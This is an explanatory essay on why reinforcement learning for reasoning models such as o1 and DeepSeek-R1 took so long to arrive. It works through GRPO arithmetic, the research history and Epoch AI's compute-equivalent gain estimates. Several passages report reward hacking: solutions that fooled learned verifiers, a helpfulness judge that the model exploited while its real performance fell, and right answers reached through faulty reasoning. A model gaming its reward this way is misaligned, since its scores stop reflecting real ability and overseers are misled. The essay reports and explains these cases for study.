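# Forecasting AI breakthroughs that look obvious only in hindsight

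## The puzzle of methods that arrive late

An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that greatly increases what an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. Some of the methods that changed the field most can be stated in a sentence or two, and researchers built them from parts they had known for years. Past breakthroughs look obvious in retrospect, which makes forecasting when the next one will appear seem easier than it is. The leading recent example of such a breakthrough is reinforcement learning for reasoning, the method behind o1, a model that OpenAI released in preview in September 2024.

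Around the turn of 2025, AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis asked why o1 had taken so long. As far as Ruthenis could tell, OpenAI had trained a language model by trial and error to solve mathematics and programming problems, with automatic checks as the signal and no clever change to the architecture. Ruthenis asked why nobody had done this in 2022, or by early 2023 at the latest, and built it into GPT-4. OpenAI may have been busy, but Google DeepMind had the money and a habit of running many odd experiments at once, and there were plenty of startups. Ruthenis also remembered people discussing the idea repeatedly in 2022 and 2023.

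### The method on one arithmetic problem

A cafeteria has 23 apples. The cooks use 20 of them for lunch and buy 6 more. How many apples does the cafeteria have?

A base model is a language model trained to predict text, before any further training for particular tasks. Given the apple problem, it continues the page with whatever is likely to come next, which could be the right number, a wrong one, or another question about fruit. The problem comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). When the prompt opened with a similar problem and only its final answer, the model gave 27. When the prompt also showed the steps for solving that similar problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave 9. The intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer are called a chain of thought. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Teaching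 LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, Ilge Akkaya, who worked on o1, compared them to the lines most people need to write on paper when they solve an integral.

The model was the same for both apple answers. It could already get 9, and a better prompt drew that ability out. Training the model to write good chains of thought without help is a short step from there, and Ruthenis thought this step obvious.

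Reinforcement learning is one way to take it. The model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a number (the reward), and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely in future. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For every question the model writes 16 attempts, and the training program works out an "advantage" for each attempt $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

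$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the apple problem reach the answer 9 and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 reach other answers and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the full text of the right attempts, including the steps, more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model keep the process stable. This example leaves out a second, equally weighted reward that DeepSeek gave for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Nobody grades the steps, so an attempt that reaches 9 through faulty reasoning gets the same reward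 as one that reasons well.

A reward of this sort is called a verifiable reward. It comes from an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a test that code must pass. For the apples, a program compares the last number with 9. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, gives exact-match answers in mathematics and pass/fail unit tests for software as typical cases. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the approach and presents it as a small change to something companies were already doing. In the older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its score serves as the reward. *Tulu 3* keeps the same objective but replaces the second model with a checking function. This is why Ruthenis remarked that the idea was doubly obvious to anyone who had already thought of human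 feedback.

The swap only helps where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Noam Brown, another of the o1 researchers, gave Sequoia Capital two extreme examples. A finished Sudoku takes moments to check, whereas checking a claim about the capital of Bhutan is as hard as knowing the capital. Mathematics and programming are closer to Sudoku.

The gains in those subjects were very large. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, and o1 solved 74%. DeepSeek's model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same exam over a single training run. A capability jump is a rise in measured ability well above what the earlier trend predicted, so identifying one requires comparing scores with that trend. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index,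 found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best score climbed 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimated that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also reported that the length of task AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

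April is five months before o1-preview, so either the dating is loose, which is likely enough with so few data points, or reasoning models were not the whole cause. Epoch AI also cautions that the tasks in these measures are mostly easy to check, which makes them well suited to this kind of training, so the acceleration elsewhere may be smaller. There is good evidence of a jump in mathematics and programming, but not of an equal jump across all tasks.

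### Three parts of a delay

The question "Why did it take so long?" covers several delays with different causes. A method cannot work until its preconditions are met. These are the things it needs, such as a component technique, a strong enough model, data or computing power. The possible date is the earliest date at which all of them were met. Search time runs from the possible date to the first working demonstration, and development time runs from that demonstration to reliable use at scale.

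One example of a precondition is that the base model in the recipe above must find right answers some of the time before training can start to improve it. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The chain-of-thought paper appeared in January 2022, 32 months before o1-preview. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first strong enough base model existed in January 2023 and that some laboratory first got the method working that November. Then the method wasn't yet possible for the first 12 months, the search took 10 months and development took another 10, so nobody was especially slow. But if the models of January 2022 were already good enough, the search took 22 months, and Ruthenis's bafflement looks much more reasonable. The two cases differ only in which models are judged good enough,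 and few people state that judgement explicitly.

The puzzle is older than AI. Crawford (2019) asked why nobody built the modern bicycle until the late 1800s, when it is a simple machine that seems to need no science. One group of explanations concerns materials: hollow metal tubes, wire-spoked wheels, and the vulcanised rubber of 1839. If a bicycle must have rubber tyres, its possible date is no earlier than 1839. But a wooden frame on metal-rimmed wheels is enough to find out whether a person can balance on two wheels. If that counts as a bicycle, the possible date is much earlier and the wait becomes search time. Because the dates depend on which version of a method is meant, the possible date here refers to the first version that works at all. Anything more that a good, cheap, popular version needs belongs to development time.

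Even a trivial idea can take a long time to develop. Brown told Sequoia Capital that after GPT-2 and GPT-3 it was clear that more data and more chips would produce a better model, yet it still took years to reach GPT-4. Hunter Lightman, the third researcher in the interview, said that academics who join OpenAI may be surprised by how many of the problems are engineering problems. The training run in *DeepSeek-R1* gives some idea of the engineering involved. It took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts, and by the end DeepSeek allowed each attempt to run to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words).

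### Results that stay private

Publication delay is separate, and occurs when a laboratory has a result but does not share it. It affects when outsiders learn of the method, not when the method first works, and it can overlap with the whole of development. An outsider who overlooks it will count the months of silence as search time and conclude that nobody had the idea when a laboratory was already scaling it up.

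There are signs of such a delay with o1. In November 2023, *Fortune* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery connected with a secret project named Q\* (Hetzner, 2023). If Q\* was an early form of o1, OpenAI had something working at least ten months before the public saw it, though the report's two anonymous sources are hardly enough to settle whether it was. Irpan (2024) noticed a smaller clue. Brown gave a university lecture on planning and search in May 2024, but the recording went online only in September, after o1's release, although recordings in that series normally go online within days. Irpan passes on the guess that somebody had asked for an embargo. Even after the release, OpenAI declined to show users the model's raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage among its reasons.

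A ten-month publication delay explains less than a third of the 32-month gap. Even a first success in the autumn of 2023 would have come well over a year after Ruthenis thought it was possible. Publication delay also cannot explain why no rival succeeded first, unless rivals were withholding results too.

### "It was obvious" as a claim

Ruthenis's question matters only if the idea was obvious in 2022. That is a claim about what people believed at the time, so it needs evidence from that period. Memories are poor evidence because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was after learning it.

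Calling an idea "obvious" can also mean more than one thing. It may have been obvious that someone could try reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and the discussions that Ruthenis remembered are decent evidence of that. But this doesn't mean people expected it to work, or to work better than other uses of the same chips and engineers. Someone could call the idea obvious and still guess, as Ruthenis did, that the plain version probably did not work and that OpenAI had needed some odd trick to fix it.

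The people who built o1 describe a path that was hard to see in advance. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the company's leaders were convinced something in this direction had to work, but that the route was never clear and a lot of the research failed. Akkaya said that it was "definitely not obvious to me for the longest time". Lightman had not expected to see a language model notice its own mistake and back up, since such models only predict the next token. These accounts may overstate the difficulty, because people who succeed seldom call the job easy. Lightman also recalled that Brown kept asking why they did not just let the model think for longer, and that the model improved each time they tried it. So at least part of the gain was available before the team tried to get it.

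Better evidence comes from what informed outsiders believed after the release, because they could see the result and still got the method wrong. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote within days of the launch that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. Others thought that the model ran an explicit search, exploring many branches of reasoning and choosing among them. In December 2024, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued against the search theory in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* and blamed the misunderstanding on how OpenAI had presented the launch. In a talk the same month, *The state of reasoning*, he summed up o1 as a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes that a program can verify.

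Secrecy explains some of the confusion, but if the recipe had been the one obvious thing to do since 2022, it should have been people's first guess. Explicit search over chains of thought was discussed just as widely in 2023, in many papers, and if Lambert is right, it was not what made o1 work. Anyone who calls the successful idea obvious should also explain why other ideas that looked equally obvious did not succeed.

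### What a forecaster should watch

How to forecast a method that arrives late depends on what delays it. If the idea already exists but a precondition is missing, a forecaster can track that precondition, such as base-model strength. If a model solves a given problem on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. At $p$ = 0.1% that is under 2%, at 1% it is about 15%, and at 5% it is about 56%. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore make a useless training method useful, and measuring $p$ on each new publicly available model gives a forecaster a fair chance of seeing this coming.

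If everything a method needs already exists and researchers only have to find the idea, there is no trend to extrapolate, and the discovery could come next month or in ten years. The forecaster can only estimate a rate of discovery. With a 20% chance each year, the chance of discovery within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the rate is constant, a long wait does not make discovery more likely in the following year. If anything, it is a reason to suspect that the rate is lower than it seemed. The forecaster has to estimate the rate from past cases, which means dating those cases correctly. Counting time spent waiting for a precondition as search time makes researchers look slower than they are and pushes the next forecast too late.

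If development is the bottleneck, the first demonstration already exists and may well have been published. After the reports about Q\*, Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* reviewed OpenAI's published work on mathematical reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI had a model write 100 chains of thought for a problem and a second model pick the best. This pair of small models did about as well as a single model with 30 times as many parameters. A May 2023 paper addressed harder problems. R&D World connected Strawberry, o1's internal code name, with STaR, a published method in which a model learns from reasoning it generated itself.

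Both outlets knew where to look, however, because by then they had rumours to follow. A reader in early 2023 would have found the same papers among many others with equally encouraging small-scale results, most of which led to nothing. It would help such a reader to know what share of promising demonstrations still work when scaled up, but estimating that share requires a record of the failures.

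## How reasoning models came to be trained by reinforcement learning

Between October 2021 and February 2024, OpenAI, DeepMind, DeepSeek and a group at Stanford published experiments that each contained much of the recipe for a reasoning model. The missing parts are easier to see with a more detailed description of the recipe than the apple problem gave.

### One update by hand

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems, with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. Jeff should get 80 dollars, but two of OpenAI's models got it wrong. One wrote the correct equation, 5x = 100, but solved it as x = 25 and answered 100. The other assigned Brad the whole 100 dollars and so calculated that Jeff got 400.

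As with the apples, a program gives each of the model's attempts a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely before the model moves on to the next problems.

Write $\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes answer $o$ to question $q$, and $r(o)$ for the reward. The average reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_o \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,r(o)$$

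Training should move the weights in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is its gradient. Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every text the model could write. But $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so the gradient is also an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(o)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, where the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. A few sampled answers are enough to estimate it. The reward is only a multiplier, so a simple program that compares two numbers can compute the reward. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the same reward multiplies every term.

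Raw rewards give a noisy estimate. If every sampled answer is right, each one is reinforced, although comparing them teaches the model nothing. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues addressed this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It replaces the raw reward with an advantage, calculated as in the apple problem, that compares each answer with the rest of its group.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the Jeff and Brad problem: 80, 80, 100 and 400. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Now imagine a toy model that can only give these three answers, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. It keeps a score for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. For this toy, the gradient reduces to a simple rule: add up the advantages of the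 samples that gave an answer, divide by four, and change that answer's score by the result (taking a learning rate of 1). The score for 80 rises by 0.5, and the scores for 100 and 400 each fall by 0.25. The new probabilities are proportional to

$$0.5\,e^{0.5}=0.824,\qquad 0.25\,e^{-0.25}=0.195,\qquad 0.25\,e^{-0.25}=0.195$$

Dividing by their sum, 1.214, gives 68%, 16% and 16%. One update has raised the chance of a right answer from 50% to 68%.

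Real updates are far smaller, and a real model uses the same weights for every answer instead of keeping a separate score for each. Training it to divide carefully on one problem can therefore also help on problems it has never seen, which is the purpose of the training.

The full GRPO objective adds the two safeguards mentioned earlier, a cap on each update and a penalty for drift:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

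$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $\rho_i$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, $D_i$ measures drift from an earlier copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. In the toy example, the ratio is now 1.36 for the right answer and 0.64 for each wrong one. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, a second step on the same four answers would change almost nothing, because all of their probabilities have already changed by more than 20% and the clipped term doesn't reward further change. DeepSeek used a much looser cap for R1, $\varepsilon$ = 10, because it found that a tight one cut off the signal from too many tokens.

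GRPO reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but such training was already possible without it. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), dates from 2017. It trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer, and uses that prediction where GRPO uses the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two using a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH, a collection of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual value of one setting, and nearly as well once DeepSeek had tuned that setting.

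### From verifiers to DeepSeekMath

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models of various sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems and their written solutions. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that this approach would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest of these, to solve 80% of the test problems.

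Their alternative was to train a verifier. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, a program labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict the label. These are the two small models described earlier, which performed about as well as one 30 times as large by picking the best of 100 solutions. Cobbe and colleagues also knew that the written steps mattered, because the 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer.

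By October 2021 OpenAI was already sampling many chains of thought per problem and marking them automatically. It used the marks to train a verifier and left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. The results were also an early warning about learned verifiers. Scores rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to solutions that fooled the verifier.

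In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the correctness of a model's answers to train that same model. They gave GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it reason through thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. The model would learn nothing this way from problems it always failed, so they also gave it the right answers to those problems as hints and had it write reasoning that led to them.

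*STaR* notes that its method can be seen as an approximation to reinforcement learning, and leaves a closer study of the link to future work. The formula it approximates is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying by 0 removes the wrong answers, so keeping only the right ones approximates the formula. In the Jeff and Brad example, this rule would raise the probability of 80, the right answer, and the wrong answers would become less likely only because probabilities have to add up to 100%.

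*STaR*'s results were mixed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, almost level with a fine-tuned GPT-3 30 times its size. On GSM8K it rose from 3.1% to only 10.7%. The method did not work with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on arithmetic. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled answers more randomly to collect more right ones, the final models got worse, because more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. A careful reader in 2022 would therefore have had an experimental reason to avoid a central feature of the later recipe, in which DeepSeek drew 16 fairly random answers to every question.

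The closest approach came in November 2022, when DeepMind applied the same loop to a model with 70 billion parameters (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*). Prompted with five worked examples, the model wrote 96 answers to each of about 7,100 GSM8K training problems. DeepMind kept the answers that ended in the right number, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. The model's error rate on test problems fell from 54.3% to 36.4% with a single attempt, and from 41.5% to 23.5% with a majority vote among 96 attempts. GPT-J had still failed on 89% of the problems after the same kind of training, and Uesato and colleagues credited the difference to their better base model.

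This looks very much like the method that Ruthenis thought somebody should have tried in 2022. DeepMind tried it and it worked, but checking only the final answer was not the best of the training signals it compared. DeepMind got its lowest error, 12.7%, by starting from a model trained on human-written solutions and then using a learned judge's scores as the reward. Training directly on final answers also seemed to produce more faulty reasoning. Among problems with the right final answer, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the solutions from the model trained this way, compared with 11.4% for a model trained only to imitate human solutions, although the raters disagreed so often that the gap is uncertain. Uesato and colleagues considered this a safety concern because a right answer can hide a wrong method. Anyone choosing a research direction from these results would probably have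 worked on better judges.

The problems were also easy, taking two to eight steps to solve, so the model had little need to write at length, let alone go back and check its work. If DeepMind had run the same loop for longer on much harder problems, it might have found what OpenAI found later, though nothing in the 2022 results showed that it would.

OpenAI worked on training better verifiers, the models that judge solutions. It published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023, and the lead author, Hunter Lightman, later worked on o1. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), OpenAI paid people to mark every step of the model's solutions and trained the verifier to predict those marks. Earlier verifiers were trained on final answers, so they were rewarded for approving solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.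 The new verifier did about 8% better. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives its score on MATH as 78.2%, while DeepSeek's figures put GPT-4 at 52.9%.

The problems were now hard enough, and the score was excellent for its time. But people had to read solutions line by line, which was expensive, and the verifier only chose among finished answers, so the model writing them learned nothing from it. Researchers soon found ways to judge steps without human readers. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several, including Math-Shepherd (2023), which judges a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the right answer. Getting the writing model to learn from the verifier was harder. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a verifier of steps is still a learned model and can be gamed, a problem that automatic checks had removed from the judging of final answers.

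In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, Shao and colleagues published results from training a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with GRPO. They drew questions from a set of 144,000, sampled 64 answers to each, and computed each answer's advantage from its group, as shown above. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also improved on Chinese mathematics tests not used in the reinforcement learning.

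DeepSeekMath still differed from R1 in three ways. Its rewards came from a learned reward model similar to Math-Shepherd's, and DeepSeek also tried retraining that model as the main model changed. Its answers could not exceed 1,024 tokens. And its reinforcement learning began from a model that had already been trained on 776,000 worked examples in a conventional style. Reinforcement learning raised its score on MATH by about five points. Someone who had followed this research since 2021 would have seen steady, useful improvements on small models, and little sign that the next version would bring a gain several times as large.

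### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without detailing how it was trained. DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero in January 2025 with a paper describing their training, and *Nature* published a version of the paper that September. The scores below come from DeepSeek's comparison, which uses OpenAI's figures for o1. They are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating for competitive programmers.

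| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 75.7 | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 759 | 2061 | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.8 | 48.9 | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
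| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |

The gains are very large in mathematics and programming contests and modest in the last two rows. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, scored 50.8%, above both o1 and R1. DeepSeek attributed R1's weak result to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because testing a repair to real software takes so long.

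For the question of delay, R1-Zero matters more than R1 because its training had very few components. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and applied reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. The rewards came only from the automatic checks described earlier. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them. In one run with a learned judge of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

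During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer without any instruction to do so. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and surged only after step 8,000, late in the run. Accuracy on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%. R1-Zero is good evidence that the method didn't need the kind of odd trick Ruthenis had suspected, at least by late 2024 and with a base model this strong.

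R1-Zero's result is weaker evidence about what was possible in 2022, because its base model, V3-Base, may have indirectly picked up some abilities from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek noted that the web pages in V3-Base's training data included many answers written by those models. V3-Base was also trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. R1-Zero's gain on AIME looks larger when measured from the base model's 15.6% than from the 39.2% scored by DeepSeek-V3, which is the same base model after ordinary further training. But V3 is an imperfect baseline too, since according to Epoch AI it had partly learned from an earlier version of R1.

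R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages within one chain of thought. To make a usable product, DeepSeek added several other training stages. It trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, trained again on about 800,000 selected samples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The first stage reduced some of the model's ability, and an intermediate version dropped to 59.0% on AIME before later training recovered the loss. The finished R1 follows instructions much better than R1-Zero, but it scores slightly lower on GPQA and much lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). Much of the training behind a released reasoning model therefore has little to do with reasoning, which made it harder for outsiders to infer o1's recipe from the product.

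None of this took an enormous amount of computing. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours and put the cost of R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers the training runs and sample preparation, but not the base model or the trials with a 30-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to scale up.

### The jump measured in training compute

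Exam scores are a poor measure of an algorithmic breakthrough, since going from 10% to 30% may be harder or easier than going from 70% to 90%. Researchers therefore often use compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated this gain for reasoning models.

The calculation starts with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, for which Epoch AI has estimates of training compute and scores on a benchmark. It fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score $s$ for training compute $C$. The simplest curve of this kind is

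$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\log_{10}C)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. Epoch AI then takes a reasoning model, o1 for instance, and the ordinary model that it probably grew from, GPT-4o. It reads off the curve the compute $C^*$ at which an ordinary model would reach o1's score, and divides by the compute $C_0$ that went into GPT-4o. The gain is $C^*/C_0$.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the ordinary model scores 50%, exactly on the curve, and the reasoning model scores 73%, which is one unit higher in the curve's exponent. If the slope $b$ is 1, each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit, so the gain is about 10x. The same two scores imply a gain of about 3x if $b$ is 2, and about 100x if $b$ is 0.5. The result depends heavily on the slope, which Epoch AI had to estimate from only a handful of models.

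The estimate for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA was about 9x. Across the models and benchmarks that Epoch AI could use, including the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value around 10x. The extra training compute behind these gains was most likely under 20% of what the ordinary model had used. Epoch AI thought the gain was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, at least on these benchmarks.

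Epoch AI had good reason to distrust its own figures, because compute-equivalent gain counts only training, and reasoning models also use more computing power when they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the Claude gain to reasoning training and half to the longer thinking, so getting the full 10x takes extra computing power for every question.

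The curve is also questionable. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, but the fit attributes all of the improvement to compute. This makes the slope too steep, which by the arithmetic above makes the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was. It is also unclear which ordinary model should be compared with each reasoning model. The benchmark data may have leaked into training, and the largest gains are stated in terms of hypothetical training runs that would need more text than exists.

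The choice of benchmarks biases the comparison in the other direction, because most of them are easy to check. Even so, only about a tenth of the benchmarks where Epoch AI could compare pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, and on most of the others reasoning models gained more than five percentage points.

The 2021 verifier's gain on GSM8K was equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in parameters, and o1's gain on GPQA to a ninefold increase in training compute. The units are not quite the same, but the verifier's number is larger. It also needed 100 attempts at every question, and nobody now regards it as the breakthrough. Epoch AI put the gain from reasoning on a par with many earlier improvements made after a model's initial training, and thought reasoning might stand out for how widely it applied. A large compute-equivalent gain on a single benchmark is therefore a weak signal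 that a method will transform the field. In early 2023 a forecaster would have done better to ask how many kinds of task showed the gain, but could not have learned this from the published experiments, which were nearly all on school mathematics.

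## Why reinforcement learning for reasoning did not come sooner

In November 2022 DeepMind had a large language model, thousands of problems with known answers, and a training loop that reinforced correct attempts. A different company released the first reasoning model 22 months later. Researchers have offered six explanations for the delay: weak base models, the wrong training data, the compute needed to sample long answers, the difficulty of getting any new method to work, misplaced attention, and secrecy.

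All six explanations can be partly true. One may explain the delay in 2022 and another the delay in 2024, and what held back a university may not have held back OpenAI. Weak models, poor data and expensive sampling would each push back the earliest date the method could have worked. Bugs and misplaced attention would lengthen the search after that date, and secrecy would only hide a success someone had already achieved.

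### Weak base models

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward needs right answers to reinforce. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability $r$, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. One attempt then succeeds with probability $r^{20}$, and the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one right answer is

$$1-\left(1-r^{20}\right)^{16}$$

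At 90% reliability per step, one attempt succeeds 12% of the time, and the group contains a right answer about 87% of the time. At 70%, only one attempt in about 1,250 succeeds, and the group contains a right answer about 1% of the time. The weaker model still gets most steps right, but the training has almost nothing to work with. Shorter problems are much more forgiving, as the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts shows:

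| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 37% | 1% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 87% |

The argument therefore holds only for long problems. School word problems take two to eight steps, and a model that gets each step right 70% of the time would find right answers to nearly all the five-step ones, so a laboratory could start training on those. If practice on short problems raised the model's reliability to 80% per step, the share of groups of attempts at 20-step problems that contain a right answer would rise from 1% to 17%, and training could move on to those problems.

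The formula also counts an attempt as failed if it contains any mistake. If the model notices and fixes half its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises from 70% to 85%, and the 20-step figure rises from 1% to 47%. So if two models make mistakes equally often but only one checks its work, that one may learn from problems on which the other learns nothing.

The models of 2022 already produced many right answers in school and competition mathematics. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model solved nearly half its test problems before the training began. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google, 2022) described Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter model that solved about a third of the competition problems in MATH at the first attempt. GPT-4 solved about half, and it finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's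 system card (2023). Each of these models could have supplied plenty of attempts worth reinforcing, two years before o1.

DeepSeek's early failures are better evidence that base models were too weak. Before R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried the same kind of training on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they became repetitive but no more accurate. DeepSeek saw gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it advised other researchers to test the method on large models.

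Size alone can't explain this, because GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and another 7-billion-parameter model did improve. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. Using about 8,000 problems and a program that checked the model's answers, they raised its score on 500 MATH problems from 52.0% to 77.4%, and on AIME from 13.3% to 23.3%. But the model did not start to behave like o1. Words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "recheck" became no more common, and its answers never grew longer than they had been before training. Yeo and colleagues suspected that the model was too small, or that it had seen too many short worked solutions.

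An experiment with two even smaller models separates the effect of size from the effect of what a model has already learned. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have about 3 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The Qwen model scored about 60% and the Llama model about 30%. Before this training, the Qwen model already tended to check results, abandon failing approaches, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target, while the Llama model rarely did any of these.

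Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on a few examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and it matched or beat the Qwen model. The examples helped about as much when their final answers were wrong. This fits the arithmetic of repaired mistakes but is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the weak-model explanation, in which right answers are what is missing. Countdown is a narrow game, though, and a habit that is enough there may not make a weak model good at competition mathematics.

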